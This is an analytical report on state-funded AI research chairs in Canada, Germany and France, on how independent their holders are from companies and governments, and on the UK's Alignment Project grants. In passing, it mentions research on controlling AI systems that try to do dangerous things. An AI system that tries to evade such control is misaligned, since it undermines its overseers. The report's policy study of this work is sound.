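The share who had considered going abroad fell from 75 to 61 per cent, but the drop may not mean much. The second set of answers adds up to only 90 per cent, so some people probably skipped the question. Among those who gave one of the four answers, about 68 per cent had considered a post abroad. The remaining difference could be chance, because so few people answered.

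Considering a job also doesn't mean being offered it or taking it. Strong AI researchers routinely look at posts in several countries, and many would have chosen Canada even without the chair, for its universities, its colleagues or their families. The 61 per cent is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share whom the chair kept in Canada or brought there than to an estimate of that share. The survey also went to chairholders, so it probably missed people who had already left.

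The 42 per cent figure is hard to take literally, because 43 of the 51 AI chairholders in the first survey also had grants from Canada's federal research agencies. A professor with a grant and students would presumably have done some research without the chair, though perhaps not the same research. Most of the others thought the scope, quality or timing of their work would have suffered, which is easier to believe.

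The 65 per cent matters most for alignment because it bears on whether a chair can move people into a new subject. Interviewees told the evaluators that five years of stable, flexible money let researchers change direction quickly, and gave AI safety as an example. This fits the evidence on HHMI's long, flexible funding. But the evaluators did not count how many chairholders had taken up safety research, or check the claim against publications. Canada Research Chairs made a similar claim about multidisciplinary work, and their publications did not support it.

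The interviews have the same weakness as the survey, because all 38 people interviewed helped to run the strategy, advised on it, worked for an organisation it funded or held a chair. The evaluators admitted that other federal programmes made it hard to isolate the strategy's effect. They dealt with this by asking stakeholders about it in more detail, which does not replace a comparison group.

Quebec's universities have also had a separate scheme for hiring AI professors since 2016, and more than 40 new people are joining with federal money from another fund, according to *Professors shaping the future of artificial intelligence in Canada* (2025) by IVADO, a Montreal-based AI consortium. A professor who moves to Montreal may therefore have come because of a CIFAR chair, an IVADO post, a federal grant or Yoshua Bengio, the deep-learning pioneer who founded Mila.

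### From second to sixth

Over the same period, Canada's share of the world's top AI researchers fell, according to the Paulson Institute, an American think tank. It estimated that Canada had 10 per cent of the top 0.5 per cent of researchers in 2019, second only to the United States, and 3 per cent in 2022, when it ranked sixth.

ISED explained that Canada's supply of AI researchers had kept growing but that other countries' had grown faster. That can explain only part of the fall. If Canada had lost no one from the elite group, the group would have had to more than triple in three years for Canada's share to fall from 10 to 3 per cent. The group is the top 0.5 per cent of the field, so it grows only as fast as the field, which probably did not triple. Some of Canada's elite researchers therefore probably left the country or dropped out of the group.

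Canada's falling share doesn't show that the chairs failed. The count relies on papers at one large machine learning conference, and in such a small group a few papers can change a country's share a lot. It also includes people who work for companies, so a corporate lab that moved its staff to California would lower Canada's share even if every professor stayed. The number of chairs rose by half between 2019–20 and 2022–23 while Canada's share fell, but the share might have fallen further without them.

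The favourable rankings are weak evidence too. ISED cited LinkedIn figures showing that Canada rose 20 places between 2015 and 2019 in net migration of people with AI skills. But CIFAR named its first chairholders only in 2018, so much of the rise may have come earlier. In a Stanford ranking of countries' AI strength, Canada slipped from second to third. CIFAR often says that its chairholders are the third most influential AI research group in the world, but that may only reflect whom CIFAR selects.

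A better test would use a matched control group, as the 2023 study of the Canada Research Chairs did, and also record where everyone worked five years later.

### Computers that came late

Canada tried to give its AI professors computing power as well as money. The second phase of the strategy included C$40 million for the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which runs the country's academic computing, to build dedicated systems between 2021 and 2026. The project, the Pan-Canadian AI Compute Environment, was to give priority to chairholders and other AI researchers.

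The first step, asking suppliers what they could provide, was three months late. The delays then grew:

| Step | Delay |
|---|---|
| Inviting bids for three systems | 1 to 1.25 years |
| Choosing the systems | 1.75 years |
| Preparing the data centres | 1.5 to 2 years |
| Allocating computing time to researchers | 1.5 years |
| Hiring staff | 1 year |

The Alliance had planned to finish these steps by mid-2023, but some slipped to early 2025. A professor whose five-year chair began in mid-2021 would have expected to use the new machines for the last three years of the term. The revised schedule cut that to about 18 months. By March 2024 the Alliance had spent C$1.2 million of the C$2.9 million planned to that point.

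ISED blamed most of the delay on procurement, because many organisations had to agree and equipment was scarce. Connecting the systems and agreeing on how to share the processors also took longer than planned. The three AI institutes wanted to move fast, but the Alliance and the department added steps to make access fair for researchers in the rest of the country. The institutes complained that nobody had explained the approval timetable in advance. Both sides had reasonable concerns, but the delay was damaging because models were growing so fast.

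The project was also too small by the time it arrived. The government had committed the C$40 million in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. This works out to about C$310,000 over five years for each of the 129 chairholders, and other researchers were to use the systems too. People involved came to see it as a stopgap, and in 2024 the government announced C$2 billion for AI computing. About half was for businesses and commercial data centres, and C$200 million was meant to expand existing academic and institute systems in the short term. ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in June 2026, still described a public supercomputer as something Canada "will build".

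A government that funds alignment professors would face the same problem if one body awarded the chairs and another bought the computers. Professors can start within months, but a shared computing system can take years. Including rented computing time in the award would avoid the wait, but that access would end with the award.

### The money nearly runs out

In a July 2025 letter, CIFAR and the three national institutes warned the government that they would be unable to recruit new chairholders after 31 March 2026. They asked for C$186 million to extend the chairs to 2036, part of a C$434 million request that also covered support for start-ups. The Canadian Press obtained the letter and published its contents six months later in *Experts warn Canada risks losing top researchers* (paNOW, 2026).

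In 2021 the government announced the second phase of the strategy as a ten-year programme, but CIFAR committed nearly all the chair money in five years. That pace partly made sense, because a five-year award made in 2026 lasts until 2031. But the programme could make no new awards after the 2026 ones. Researchers look for jobs nine to twelve months ahead, so someone choosing in autumn 2025 between Toronto and a university abroad could not be sure that a chair would be available.

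The autumn 2025 budget did not include the money. In May 2026, CIFAR spent its last C$24 million on the 42 chairs. Elissa Strome, who runs the strategy at CIFAR, told Hemmadi that all existing chairs had funding until at least March 2027, so there would be no gap if the government acted within the year. Two weeks later, the government promised to increase the number of chairs to nearly 200.

The number of new chairs needed to reach 200 depends on the starting count. McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, put the increase at roughly 70, which matches the strategy's starting count of 130. CIFAR had just announced 143, which would leave about 57. At the May average of C$570,000 per award, 200 five-year awards would cost about C$114 million, less than the C$130 million the strategy sets aside for turning the institutes' research into businesses.

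The first appointments under the new strategy came in November. McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* lists six new chairholders and one renewal, Timothy O'Donnell, who was already on the May list. If nobody left in the meantime, the programme would have about 149 chairholders, some 50 short of its goal. One of the two new McGill chairholders, AJung Moon, develops ways to test whether robots and other AI systems are safe before people use them. The other, David Meger, works on robots that can cope with forests, oceans and other unpredictable places. Both are reasonable choices for a general AI programme, but the programme reserves no chairs for alignment research.

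The warning worked, but the episode shows how much the programme depends on political timing. The institutes had to lobby for almost a year to keep a scheme that ministers regularly praised. Alignment research has less support in government than AI in general, so a chair programme in alignment would probably be less likely to survive a similar gap.

### Germany and France

Germany's national AI strategy set a goal of 100 new AI professorships. The centre ScaDS.AI, run by universities in Dresden and Leipzig, planned to create up to 12 of them, plus two Humboldt Professorships. ScaDS.AI's *AI Professors* lists holders for six of the 12. The first started in April 2022, three more in the spring of 2024, one in May 2025 and one in April 2026.

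Hiring professors is slow in Germany, and the best candidates had other offers, so the centre may not be to blame for the pace. At least one of the six, Michael Färber, moved from Karlsruhe, also in Germany, so his appointment did not by itself add to the number of AI researchers in the country. The six work on subjects such as computer vision, data privacy and software for analysing data, and none holds a chair in alignment.

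One of the first Humboldt Professorships for AI brought Aimee van Wynsberghe, who studies the ethics of AI, from Delft to Bonn in 2021. Bonn created a new professorship in the applied ethics of AI for her, according to the Humboldt Foundation's *A Boost for Germany as a Science Base*. She called the award a "courageous step" because her field was so new. This is the closest example in these programmes of what an alignment chair would do, which is to use a large award to establish a subject that a university did not yet have.

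In Leipzig, one appointment led to others. The bioinformatician Jens Meiler came from the United States with an ordinary Humboldt Professorship, and the university promised him seven posts for professors or group leaders. It had filled six of them by 2022. Meiler then helped to nominate the statistician Sayan Mukherjee, of Duke University, for a Humboldt Professorship in AI. The foundation chose these cases to advertise the programme, so they show only what can happen when an appointment goes well, but they are consistent with the evidence on star recruits in evolutionary biology.

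Following its 2018 AI strategy, France funded chairs within four new AI institutes, in Paris, Grenoble, Toulouse and Nice. As in Canada, the holders belong to a national network as well as a university, which makes it easier for them to share students and equipment.

### Who leaves

When the Canadian institutes asked for more money, they said chairholders had left for Elon Musk's company xAI, ETH Zurich and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. All three departures were losses for Canada, but only the move to xAI removed a possible outside check on AI companies.

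The number of departures has to be inferred from CIFAR's totals. There were 126 chairholders in July 2025, three fewer than in 2023–24. CIFAR then announced two new ones in October and 22 in May, which would make 150, but the May total was 143. Unless CIFAR counted differently on the two occasions, about seven people must have left or reached the end of their terms in less than a year. That would be a loss of around 5 per cent a year, which is not alarming for a field with such high salaries outside universities. The totals do not show how many of the seven went to companies, and one or two may have retired.

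Some professors could work for a university and a company at the same time, so the chairs did not have to compete with every industry offer. Interviewees told the first evaluators that joint positions with industry helped attract people to Canada and keep them there. The arrangement can also bring people back to universities. Michael Bowling, Patrick Pilarski and Richard Sutton led Google DeepMind's Edmonton office until the company closed it. All three were still professors at the University of Alberta in May 2026, when CIFAR renewed their chairs.

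Canada welcomes some departures. In the second survey, 19 per cent of chairholders said their research had led to new companies, 18 in all. The June 2026 strategy pays for "founders-in-residence" at the institutes, and a new venture fund aims to raise US$100 million for start-ups that begin there. A professor who leaves to found a successful Canadian company is a good result for the government, but would be a loss for a programme meant to produce outside checks on AI companies.

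Professors' departures also affect their universities' students. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), studied AI professors who left universities for industry between 2004 and 2018. Students at the affected universities went on to found fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was clearest when the professors were tenured, worked on deep learning or came from leading universities. Gofman and Jin thought the most likely reason was that the students had learnt less about AI. If so, the departures would also make those students less likely to become good alignment researchers.

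### Where the students go

Students may be the chairs' most important product. Chairholders' students completed 254 degrees in 2022–23 and 310 in 2023–24, or a little over two per chairholder each year. The target was 160 by 2026, which was probably too low, since the programme passed it years early. Members of the three institutes supervised 504 students and postdoctoral researchers in 2017–18 and 1,431 three years later, though some of that growth came from the institutes adding members.

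Nobody seems to know where these graduates work. ISED had planned to survey former trainees for its first programme evaluation but had contact details only for participants in a separate scheme for young professors. The second programme evaluation counted the graduates but did not track their careers. Davidson wrote only that many continue in academia and industry. CIFAR could easily find out by asking each chairholder once a year where the previous year's graduates went.

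According to the 2024 edition of Stanford's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics on the field, 70.7 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2022, and 20 per cent stayed in academia. In 2011 the two shares were about equal. The share of new AI professors who came from industry fell from 13 per cent in 2019 to 7 per cent in 2022.

If the Canadian chairholders' 310 graduates had followed the same pattern, about 220 would have joined companies and about 60 would have stayed in academia. The true split is probably different, since many of the 310 may have had master's degrees. Some of those who joined companies may be doing alignment research there, which could be very useful. But a chair programme meant to increase the number of people checking frontier labs from outside could not count them, so it would have to create jobs for its graduates as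 well as its professors.

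## Are publicly funded AI professors independent of companies and of governments?

A state chair gives an AI professor some money that no company controls. But holders of the Canadian and German chairs can still work for a company, take its grants or rely on its models. They also depend on the government that funds them, which has its own views about which research is useful.

A professor can depend on a company without ever distorting a result. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) uses a strict definition of conflict of interest. Someone whom others trust to judge a matter has a conflict if another interest tends to make that judgement less reliable, even if the person never acts on it. Under this definition, a professor who also works for a company automatically has a conflict. The definition suits professors who check frontier labs, because outsiders can't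 see how a professor concluded that a model was safe and can only look at what the professor stood to lose by concluding otherwise.

### How a professor comes to depend on a company

| What the professor needs | What the company can do | Does a state chair remove the dependence? |
|---|---|---|
| Research money | Stop paying grants | Partly, because most groups cost more than the award |
| Second salary | End the job | No, unless the award forbids outside posts |
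| Compute | Withdraw free computing time | Only if the state supplies enough compute |
| Access to models | Refuse it or set conditions | No |
| Co-authors | Steer the question and vet the paper | No, but the professor can more easily work without them |
| Jobs for students | Hire someone else's students | No |

A Canadian AI chair pays for one or two doctoral students, so a professor who wants a larger group must find the rest of the money elsewhere, and companies are an obvious source. But a chairholder who fell out with every company could still test open-weight models with a student or two, which a professor funded entirely by company grants could not do.

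Compute is harder to replace, since the machines Canada promised its AI researchers came one to two years late. Companies can fill the gap with cloud credits. The Vector Institute in Toronto already passes Google Cloud credits on to the firms it works with, according to ISED. A professor might receive such credits without conditions, but the donor could stop them at any time, and moving a testing system to another company's servers takes work.

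Funding for a chair cannot buy access to a frontier model, and outsiders can learn less and less about these models without such access. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, industry produces more than 90 per cent of notable AI models, and the developers of the most capable ones increasingly withhold their training code, dataset size and parameter count.

Concern for students' job prospects may be the least visible of these pressures. Most new AI PhDs in North America join companies, so a professor who embarrasses a large employer might worry about hurting the next graduate's chances of a job there. There seems to be no study of how often professors worry about this or whether it changes what they publish. A chair does not remove the worry, because it ends at about the time the students start looking for work.

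### How many AI researchers take company money?

The best-known count of professors with company funding, now old, is in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which used the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding sources could be established, 77 (52 per cent) had received a grant or award from a large technology company. The other 118 had not published enough information, so the true share could be anywhere from 29 per cent, if none of them had taken company money, to 73 per cent, if all of them had.

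Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, 58 per cent (19 of 33) had company funding. The share was the same among all the professors who worked on AI (48 of 83), so the ethicists seem to have been no more likely to take company money than their colleagues. This weakens the case that companies courted their potential critics. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted company-funded PhDs and past jobs, including internships, 32 of the 33 ethicists had some financial tie, though an internship fifteen years ago is a weak reason to doubt a professor's independence. They studied four elite universities and warned that the results may not hold elsewhere.

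Counts of individual papers give much lower figures. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched for company funders in the acknowledgements of almost 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded less than 2 per cent of the papers in 2015, 11 per cent in 2020 and 9 per cent in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, public and non-profit bodies funded 51 per cent. The two studies are compatible, because a professor who won one Google award in ten years counts as company-funded in a survey of people but may have thanked Google in only two or three papers.

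At five AI conferences, the share of papers with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen since, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026). Joint papers by universities and companies followed a similar path, according to *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Academic AI research is not necessarily becoming more independent, since Gnewuch and Ruas suggested that large companies may be publishing through their own channels instead. Companies also still strongly influence the subjects closest to alignment. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that, in generative AI, company papers on safety and reliability collect far more citations than academic ones, although companies publish fewer of them. It also found little co-authorship between companies and academia but a lot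 of movement of staff. A professor who never writes a paper with a lab may therefore still spend years on questions that the lab's researchers posed, or hope to work there next.

Acknowledgements also miss many ties. The most careful evidence comes from a neighbouring field, social media research, where companies also control the systems academics want to study. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money or written papers with their staff. They counted only ties recent enough to fall under the journals' disclosure rules, which go back three to five years.

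By this measure, 49 per cent of the articles had ties to a company, but a reader of the articles could have identified ties in only 20 per cent. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had such ties. The most common tie was earlier co-authorship, which many scientists would not think of as a competing interest, so the authors were not necessarily hiding anything. However, the public records were very incomplete. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared them with the CVs of journal editors, the records showed only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

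Only 21 per cent of the 1,210 social media researchers had company ties, and a tenth of the researchers accounted for 79 per cent of the years of company support. Ties were most common among prominent researchers. Those with six or more articles in these journals almost always had one, and editors with company ties had handled about a third of the articles that academic editors oversaw. If alignment research is similar, the senior researchers a government would most like to appoint are also the most likely to have worked with a lab. A government could find independent candidates more easily among younger researchers, who have shorter records.

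*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that five of the 17 authors of an article calling for evidence-based AI policy had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. They included a vice-president of AI research at Meta and several start-up founders. Politicians who took the article as advice from independent scholars would have been mistaken, even if its arguments were sound.

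### Does company money change the findings?

Medicine has the best evidence on this, because researchers have compared thousands of drug studies by who paid for them. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* covered 75 papers that made such comparisons. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to draw a conclusion that favoured it. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

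The usual quality checks did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies assigned patients to treatments as properly as other studies did, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The bias probably comes from choices these checks don't cover, such as the comparison drug, the dose and which results to emphasise. Sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their results less often.

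Research seems to be slightly more independent of a company when others help fund it. Among 409 highly cited company-sponsored clinical trials from 2019 to 2022, the results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of those funded only by companies and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding, according to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*. The difference may, however, arise because companies pay for the whole trial when they already expect a good result. Outsiders could get the data from only five of the 409 trials.

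Company sponsorship does not always inflate reported benefits. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal studies of statins, a group of cholesterol drugs, reported larger benefits when they had no company money. Even so, 18 of 19 company-sponsored studies drew favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 others, a difference that could be chance. A company testing a drug on animals has reason to want the truth, since a false success leads to an expensive failure in people. A frontier lab similarly has good reason to want its private tests to be accurate, but less reason when regulators or customers will use the results to decide whether to accept a model.

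The drug evidence applies most directly when a lab pays a professor to test the lab's own model, because the company has a product to sell and can influence the choice of test, as in a drug trial. It applies much less to a professor who once received a general research award from Google and now studies another company's open-weight model. The figure of 1.27 can't be applied to model evaluations, because nobody seems to have compared them by funder in the same way.

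Model evaluations leave more room for bias than drug trials do, but the direction of the bias is harder to predict. Drug researchers have settled methods, such as randomising patients, which limit how much a sponsor can influence a result. Evaluators of AI models have to decide how hard to try to make a model misbehave, and an evaluator who gives up early will report a safer model. A drug company always wants its drug to work, whereas an AI lab might want a test to show that its model is weak at hacking, which would make it easier to release, or strong, which would impress customers.

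Companies can also influence research by deciding which questions get money. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that the American tobacco industry's research council paid for a great deal of good science, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco. The people who chose the projects would not fund proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. Their intentions came to light only through lawsuits. Abdalla and Abdalla do not accuse technology companies of the same intentions, but argue that funding can influence research in this way even when nobody plans it.

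In social media research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found company ties unusually common in work on why people share false news, and unusually rare in work on the effects of the platforms themselves. They could not show that the money caused the difference. In alignment research, a lab could fund only work on making models more reliable, and none on whether its own safety claims are true, and every resulting paper could still be honest. This influence over which questions get studied is the kind a state chair is best suited to remove, because its holder does not need a company to approve the question.

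### The companies on Canada's list of chairs

CIFAR lists its AI chairholders with their affiliations, and 13 of the first 100 in alphabetical order have a company affiliation. Aishwarya Agrawal, Michael Bowling, Jeff Clune, Chris Maddison and Doina Precup are listed with DeepMind, and Roger Grosse with Anthropic. The others are listed with Nvidia, Microsoft, Samsung, Cohere, ServiceNow, Hugging Face or, in one case, both Google Brain and a start-up. Company posts are much rarer in science as a whole. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* describes a study which found that, even among authors with several affiliations, fewer than 5 per cent in any discipline combined a university with a company.

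The list does not reliably show who is independent. Bowling still appears with DeepMind, although the company has closed the Edmonton office he helped lead. Clune's entry does not mention the start-up he recently helped found. Alán Aspuru-Guzik's entry names no company either, although the news column on the same page links him to a new Toronto drug developer. Anyone looking for a chairholder with no stake in a company would have to investigate each person separately.

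Bowling and the two other chairholders who ran the Edmonton office would not necessarily be lenient with Google DeepMind. A former employer has less influence over a professor than a current one, and closing their office probably did not make them more loyal to the company. Their experience running a corporate lab could also help them judge a company's claims about its work. However, they might still own shares or be bound by confidentiality agreements, and CIFAR's list does not include this information.

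The government treats ties to companies as an achievement. ISED's programme evaluation reported 357 active partnerships in 2023–24, against a target of 250 by March 2026. The strategy had already passed that target in 2021–22, with 314. The partners included non-profit organisations and public bodies as well as companies. Of the chairholders surveyed, 48 per cent had collaborated with the private sector, and two-thirds of those said this had led to new or improved products, processes or services. The three national institutes also have a target of raising half their revenue from outside the federal government. Some of this comes from provinces, and some from companies through partnerships and fees.

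The strategy's intended outcomes include more collaboration, more trained people, more investment in commercial projects and economic benefits, but not independence. This is reasonable for a strategy that exists largely to help Canadian firms use AI. Still, if a chairholder gave up a company post to test frontier models impartially, the programme's figures would get slightly worse.

The published evaluations of the Canada Research Chairs, the Excellence Chairs and Germany's Excellence Initiative do not appear to measure how many funded professors had company posts, shares or grants. The closest measure is Carayol and Maublanc's count of joint papers with companies. Nobody therefore knows whether state chairs make professors more independent than they would otherwise be, although an annual declaration of interests would help answer the question.

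### One professor, two employers

Facebook adopted dual affiliation as a deliberate strategy before it became an incidental feature of Canada's chair list. Facebook (2018) described a network of researchers who split their time between its AI lab and a university, including Joelle Pineau at McGill and Pascal Vincent at the Université de Montréal, and compared the arrangement to the way many professors of medicine, law and business work. CIFAR's list now gives Pineau's affiliations as McGill and the AI company Cohere.

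The best evidence in favour comes from *I, Google* (Yue, 2023), which studied 3,965 AI researchers who held both university and company posts. Papers with company involvement received an average of 115 citations, compared with 38 for other papers. Most of the gap arose because companies hired people who were already good. Yue therefore compared papers that the same person wrote with a university team and with a company team. The company papers still received 12 to 44 per cent more citations, after adjusting for field, and were 54 per cent more likely to be among the most cited 5 per cent. The advantage was larger at firms with more research resources.

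Yue's explanation is that companies help researchers by providing resources such as compute and data but hurt them by constraining their choice of subject, and that in AI the help outweighs the harm. Geoffrey Hinton's work at Google on distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one, is an example. Researchers at Cornell had the basic idea almost ten years earlier, but Google's data and computers let Hinton's team show that it worked for large neural networks. An alignment researcher could benefit similarly by seeing how a frontier model misbehaves instead of guessing from a small one.

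People who leave for industry altogether may do less well. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive* (2026) summarises a study of 143,000 AI researchers by Jurowetzki and colleagues, who found that the longer researchers spent in industry, the less cited and less novel their work became. Together, the two studies tentatively suggest that keeping a university affiliation is better for a researcher's work than leaving, though they used different methods and samples.

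In a 2018 blog post titled "You Cannot Serve Two Masters", Ben Recht, David Forsyth and Alexei Efros argued against dual affiliation, in which professors also work for companies. They said it harms students and holds back research and innovation, as Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018) reported. Their concern about students is easy to understand, since Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University, spent 80 per cent of his time at the company, which left one day a week for the university.

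According to GeekWire, LeCun replied that Facebook took only one or two people from each university, paid the universities millions and was "not too possessive" about intellectual property. The money was meant to free professors from fundraising, and Facebook also planned to support PhD students. This is a fair answer to the charge that companies were emptying departments, but it is less convincing on independence, because both the professor and the department receive company money.

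Jitendra Malik, a Berkeley professor who had joined Facebook's lab, told Axios that researchers there chose their own subjects and could publish results that reflected badly on the company. Oren Etzioni, who ran the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, answered that corporate labs are "also accountable to the corporation". Malik's description may have been true of Facebook's lab in 2018, but leaked documents later showed Google telling its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research, as Abdalla and Abdalla noted. A company can allow free publication until its interests are at stake, and an outsider can't tell in advance which subjects it will find sensitive.

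Etzioni suggested splitting professors' time evenly instead of 80–20. This would help students but do little for independence. Even a professor who spends one day a week at a lab can earn enough there to care about keeping the job, and usually promises to keep the lab's secrets. The comparison with medicine has the same weakness. Many medical professors treat patients at a hospital, but few people would accept them as that hospital's independent inspectors.

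Dual affiliation is probably good for alignment research but bad for checking labs. Other researchers can test a new training method, so it hardly matters who paid for the work. But when a professor tells the public whether a company's claim is true, a second job at an AI company makes the answer less trustworthy. Checking only rival companies would not fully solve this, since an Anthropic employee who found a fault in an OpenAI model would be helping Anthropic. For this reason, Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted money from any of the four companies as a tie, even in articles about another company's platform.

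### The Hinton Chair

The critics who spoke to Axios preferred that companies fund research through grants, fellowships and endowed chairs rather than by hiring professors. The University of Toronto now has such a chair, the Hinton Chair in Artificial Intelligence. Google gave C$10 million and the university matched it, according to U of T Magazine's *A New Chair for the Next Stage of AI*. At a payout of 5 per cent, the C$20 million endowment would provide C$1 million a year. That is as much as Canada's largest Excellence Chairs provide, and the endowment would continue after they expire.

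An endowment gives a donor less power than a yearly grant does. Once the university has the money, Google can't threaten to stop paying if the chairholder publishes something awkward. The professor will also work for the university, not Google. An endowed chair is much better for independence than an arrangement in which a professor spends four days a week at a lab.

Google's gift still affects what the university does. The university had to find C$10 million of its own, so every dollar from Google directed another dollar to a subject that Google cares about. Universities also hope for further gifts, which might make a dean nervous about a chairholder who specialised in finding faults in Google's models. The university's announcement lists faster diagnoses, safer transport, smarter use of natural resources and helping to ensure that AI develops responsibly as aims, but does not mention checking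 AI companies. It also does not state who chooses the chairholder or what happens if the research displeases the donor.

The university could settle most of these doubts by publishing the gift agreement. Even then, a Hinton chairholder who found Google's safety claims justified would have to persuade people who knew that Google had helped fund the chair. The chair could still be excellent for general alignment research, or for testing other companies' models if readers considered Google's rivalry with them a minor problem. The same question arises wherever public and company money are mixed, including in AISI's alignment fund.

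### Depending on the government

A professor who takes state money instead of company money still depends on a funder with its own interests. Governments choose priorities partly for economic reasons, and Canada's have mostly concerned growth and talent. Hemmadi reported that when CIFAR announced its 42 chairs in May 2026, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the chairs would ensure that future AI was "developed and deployed right here in Canada". A professor whose tests made a promising Canadian company look unsafe would not be advancing that goal.

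Canadian ministers do not pick the chairholders, and the new appointments included Blair Attard-Frost, a prominent voice in debates about the country's AI policy. The government's influence comes mainly through the budget, which it can let run out without criticising anyone's research. While CIFAR waited for an answer to its request for C$186 million, everyone who hoped for a new or renewed chair had a reason to stay on good terms with the minister. CIFAR's Elissa Strome said the programme would have been in trouble if there had been no conversation about AI in the previous nine months. There is no evidence that anyone withheld criticism as a result, but self-censorship rarely leaves evidence.

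A government can also take back money it has already awarded, as the United States did in 2025. In April it froze more than US$2 billion in research funding at Harvard after the university rejected its demands on matters such as hiring and admissions. A federal judge ruled the freeze unlawful in September, but by then many laboratories had gone months without the money. Also in spring 2025, the National Science Foundation, the main public funder of American academic computer science, cancelled grants on subjects that no longer matched its priorities. These included misinformation, which is close to some alignment research, such as testing whether chatbots mislead people.

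Tenure protects a professor's job but does not pay students or engineers. A professor with no company ties and a single government grant can therefore lose the ability to do research just as quickly as one who relies on a company.

A company can also use the state against a researcher. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, the tobacco companies Philip Morris and RJ Reynolds worked with American politicians to deny federal funding to Stanton Glantz, a scientist who opposed them, through a clause in a government spending bill. Glantz did not need tobacco money, so the companies targeted the public funding he relied on. An AI company could try the same with an alignment professor, and would find it easier if the professor's whole budget came from a single programme that ministers had to renew every few years.

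## Who pays for alignment research at universities now, and how stable is the money?

No government appears to run a chair programme for alignment or AI safety. Professors who work on alignment mostly combine a university salary, and sometimes a general AI chair, with project grants that last one or two years. AI companies pay for part of the best-known public fund. In 2026, governments and philanthropists promised far more money to new research organisations outside universities than to professors.

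Canada's new AI strategy, released in June 2026, raised the number of general AI chairs but created none for safety. Canada is instead spending C$50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), a government body that tracks AI risks and tests models, according to the Federation for the Humanities and Social Sciences' *Federation's response to Canada's new National AI Strategy*. Singapore pays for visiting professorships that pair local AI researchers with leading scientists from other institutions. Computing staff at the National University of Singapore won six of these grants, and at least one of the projects is about making AI agents secure and responsible. The conclusion is less certain for the European Union, China, Japan and South Korea, where a small scheme would be easy to overlook.

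### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to bring researchers from many fields into alignment. It wanted work on how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try to, and on how to design systems that do not try. Universities, non-profits and companies could apply, and AISI welcomed people new to the subject, according to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*.

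The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications for alignment research funding from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13. The grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000, based on a total fund of £27 million. The recipients work in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

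AISI awarded the grants quickly. Applicants first described the problem in up to 500 words, and AISI's timetable allowed one week to screen these applications. Shortlisted teams then had four weeks to write a full proposal with help from an adviser AISI assigned. AISI announced the grants in February 2026, seven months after the launch, whereas many Canada Excellence Research Chairs took about three years to start work.

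Many of the winners brought skills from other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology study how rules and incentives shape behaviour, and are applying that theory to the control of AI systems. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Grants like these seem to be a cheap way to interest established professors in alignment, since the professors can use methods they already know. But the projects are less than a year old, so it is too early to tell whether anyone will stay in the field when the money ends.

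AISI normally pays each month for work already done, once a team has reported on its milestones. A university therefore pays the wages first and claims them back, which a small non-profit might struggle to do. A professor working to milestones also has less freedom than a chair would give to drop a plan when a new model makes it obsolete.

### Companies inside a public fund

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), a fifth of the fund. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contribute, alongside Canadian and Australian public bodies and several philanthropic funders, but AISI's announcement gives an amount only for OpenAI.

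OpenAI stated in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence the selection process and only lets AISI fund more of the proposals that reviewers had already approved. The dates support this, since applicants submitted their full proposals in October 2025 and OpenAI joined the following February. But Anthropic and Amazon Web Services belonged to the coalition from the beginning, and AISI's guidance allowed each funder to score applications by its own criteria. There is no evidence that either company used its own criteria to block a project. It would still help if AISI published which funder paid for each project, so that readers could see whether any lab had paid for research on its own models.

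OpenAI hopes independent researchers will explore theory and unconventional ideas, and thinks frontier labs are best placed for research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute. This is a sensible way to divide the search for new alignment methods, but it would be a bad way to check the labs, because only the companies would have the models.

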